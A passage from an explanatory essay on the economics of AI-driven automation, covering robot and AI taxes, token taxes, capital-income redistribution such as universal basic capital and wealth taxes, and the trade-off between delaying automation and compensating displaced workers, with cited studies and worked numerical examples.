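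Investing the profits may restore spending without restoring the jobs. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, reports that a typical large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker works with around $700,000 of capital, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. He also argues that data centres have so far come at the expense of other investment. Construction and chip-making employ people too, but only while the building continues. This concern is more about scarce capital, which can hold wages down even when total spending is high, than about a shortage of customers.

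The data so far don't show a layoff trap. Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits during mass layoffs would distinguish a trap, and they accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce one. Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston, in research summarised by ProMarket, find that production, employment and wages are rising in industries exposed to generative AI, with most of the extra revenue going to profits. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that young workers in exposed occupations are the first to be hurt, while employment among older workers in the same occupations has been stable or growing. These findings don't rule out a trap if displacement speeds up.

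### Robot taxes as a substitute for redistribution

Some economists would tax automation even if every worker could borrow and total spending never fell. They argue that redistributing income afterwards is costly.

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not interfere with firms' choice of inputs, even if it wants to redistribute a lot. It should let firms produce as much as possible and then use other taxes to share the proceeds. An important condition is that the government can set a separate tax rate for each kind of labour, so it could help workers who compete with robots by taxing them less. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn, so a routine worker pays the same tax as anybody else with the same income. High tax rates on people who earn more also discourage them from working. A robot tax raises demand for routine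 workers and narrows the wage gap before income tax, so the income tax doesn't have to redistribute as much.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still working. Once they retire, the best tax is zero. Younger people can choose their occupation knowing that robots are coming, and a permanent tax would encourage them to train for routine jobs.

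Whether to tax robots also depends on the rest of the tax system. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if the United States kept its current type of income tax, it could reduce inequality by making that tax more progressive and adding a robot tax, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. A redesigned income tax would achieve the same reduction with a smaller loss. If the government instead keeps the current system and adds a cash payment to everyone, taxing robots is best as long as automation is partial. Once machines do all the routine work, routine workers have no wages left for the tax to protect.

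Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula that calculates the best tax on a technology from evidence on how it changes wages across the income distribution. For robots in the United States, they estimate that the best tax is low, about 1% to 4%. They also show that the best tax may shrink as automation advances, even while inequality grows.

Beraja and Zorzi point out that both of these papers treat automation as efficient in itself, so the government gives up some output for more equality. In their model, slowing automation improves both if displaced workers can't borrow. In a model with a single household, neither reason for a tax applies, because there is nobody to redistribute to and the household never runs out of credit.

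A low tax wastes little because it blocks only the least useful machines. Suppose the tax is 5% and a worker costs 100. A machine that costs 80 now costs the firm 84, so the firm still installs it. A machine that costs 97 now costs about 102, so the worker keeps the job and society gives up a saving of only 3. The blocked machines are examples of "so-so" automation, whose small cost savings make it most likely to lower wages. Waste grows faster than the tax because a higher tax blocks more machines, and each additional one would have saved more. If the blocked machines are spread evenly over the range of possible savings, doubling the tax quadruples the waste.

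The right time to tax AI may be different, since AI affects cognitive workers more than routine ones. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that the best policy includes a tax on AI once cognitive workers start considering a move into manual work, and suggests that this could happen soon. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, many of them do switch, but wages in other occupations rise by a third, so many of the people an AI tax would protect are still well paid.

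Deciding what to tax is also hard. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveys the debate, notes sceptics' view that automation taxes are difficult to define, administer and justify. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, and one study suggests that it may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. For AI, some American politicians and executives have proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Wossnig reports the objection that the price of a token has been falling roughly 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax would soon be crushing, while one that the government kept adjusting to the price would soon be negligible. AI companies also decide for themselves how to divide text into tokens, and a token tax would not distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them.

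### Sharing the income from capital

A robot tax works by supporting wages, so it can do little for people in an economy where AI does almost all the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies for three stages of AI: a tool that people use, a replacement for people in some essential tasks, and a replacement in all of them. In its framework, production needs physical capital, such as computer hardware and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions, physical capital grows more slowly than AI, and the share of income going to physical capital approaches 100%.

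Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, can lastingly reduce inequality at that stage. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital itself. Another is a basic income that the government pays from capital taxes and increases in line with capital income. The link to capital income matters because a fixed payment would fall behind as incomes grew. Suppose capital earns 90% of national income and a 30% tax on those earnings pays everyone 27% of the average income. If incomes grew by 10% a year and the payment stayed fixed, it would be worth only about 10% of the average after ten years.

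By design, the framework leaves people's preferences unspecified, so it can't be used to estimate how much saving a capital tax would discourage. That effect depends on the same assumption about households that determined who gains from automation. In the earlier example where machines do half of all tasks, suppose the government taxes capital income at 20% and gives the revenue to workers. The figures below are per worker and ignore depreciation.

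| | Wage before the tax | Wage after the tax | Transfer | Wage plus transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household, unlimited supply of capital | 10.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Fixed supply of capital | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0.80 | 4.77 |

In a model with one household, the after-tax return on capital has to go back to 10% in the long run, so the pre-tax return rises to 12.5%. Capital per worker falls from 100 to 64, and workers lose more in wages than they receive in transfers. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd's well-known arguments from the 1980s against taxing capital in the long run rest on saving responses of this kind. If the supply of capital is fixed, owners bear the whole tax and workers gain 20%. The actual saving response lies somewhere in between. As the labour share approaches zero, there are hardly any wages left for the tax to reduce, though it could still slow growth.

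Wossnig simulates taxes in an automating economy where some households persistently earn higher returns on their wealth than others. Without redistribution, the richest 1% own about 24% of all wealth, and the Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taxes on wealth reduce the Gini coefficient to about 0.15. An income tax that funds a basic income leaves it near 0.63, because recipients spend most of the payments while large fortunes keep growing. If the government promises a basic income without raising enough tax, its debt grows out of control.

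In the simulation, a 2% wealth tax reduces the wealth people declare by about 1.5%, and they gradually move another 4% abroad. This avoidance hardly changes the results, which depend mostly on how much returns differ between households. But the model assumes the economy always produces as much as it can, so it can't be used to test the layoff trap. It also measures inequality rather than welfare, and a lower Gini coefficient doesn't by itself mean that poorer people consume more.

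Who owns the AI matters even more than the choice between income and wealth taxes. When AI companies are based at home, as in the United States, the government can tax their owners. A country that uses foreign AI, such as Britain, pays licence fees abroad. Wossnig sets these fees at about an eighth of output. Taxes on robots, tokens, company profits or residents' wealth largely miss them. Only a tax on the fees, or on what AI companies earn in the country, captures much of the money.

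### Delay or compensation

The main argument against slowing automation is that everyone has to wait for its benefits. Suppose automation will eventually raise output by 10%. If half of the transition takes 16 years, output is 5% higher after 16 years. Beraja and Zorzi's best policy stretches that half to 22 years, so output is only about 4% higher after 16 years. Firms spend less on machines in the meantime, which offsets part of the loss. If AI also led to better medicine, the delay would mean that some people die before the benefits arrive.

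A tax in one country could also push automation to other countries. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and suggest that countries coordinate or tax imports that foreign firms produce with AI, as some climate policies do with carbon.

Direct help avoids these costs. The displaced worker who loses 10 now and gains 12 next year needs a loan of 10. If the government lends it at 5%, automation makes this worker better off and there is no longer a reason to slow it. Beraja and Zorzi accept that a government could do better with transfers than with any automation tax if the transfers removed borrowing limits entirely. They doubt that governments can do this, partly because the necessary taxes would discourage work and might leave other people short of cash. A loan also doesn't help workers whose income never recovers, who need a transfer or insurance instead. Litan offers one design for such insurance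 in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

In Beraja and Zorzi's calculations, the government would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to match the 0.80% gain that worker gets from slower automation. The supplements would cost $200 billion for every 10 million workers, far more than the United States spends on its programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and they still wouldn't fully compensate the workers. But slowing automation lowers consumption for other workers and later generations, a loss that doesn't appear in any government budget.

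Growth may not provide the money for transfers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%. If public services grow in line with what people want, the yearly deficit rises by nearly 1% of output at current tax rates. If the government keeps services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.5%, which would leave some money for displaced workers. Services could grow by 7.3% before the deficit started to rise, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

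Whether it makes more sense to delay automation or compensate workers depends largely on how much the machine saves. If a machine costs 97 a year and the worker costs 100, the saving would cover only 3% of the worker's old wage, so compensation would need another source of money. Keeping the worker in the job for a few more years would cost society only 3 a year. If AI does the same work for 20, the saving could pay the worker 80% of the old wage for life. Stopping the firm from using it would take a tax of 400% and waste 80 a year. A tax of 5% to 7% would hardly delay AI this cheap, so the workers it replaces would depend on the government to collect part of the saving and pay it to them.
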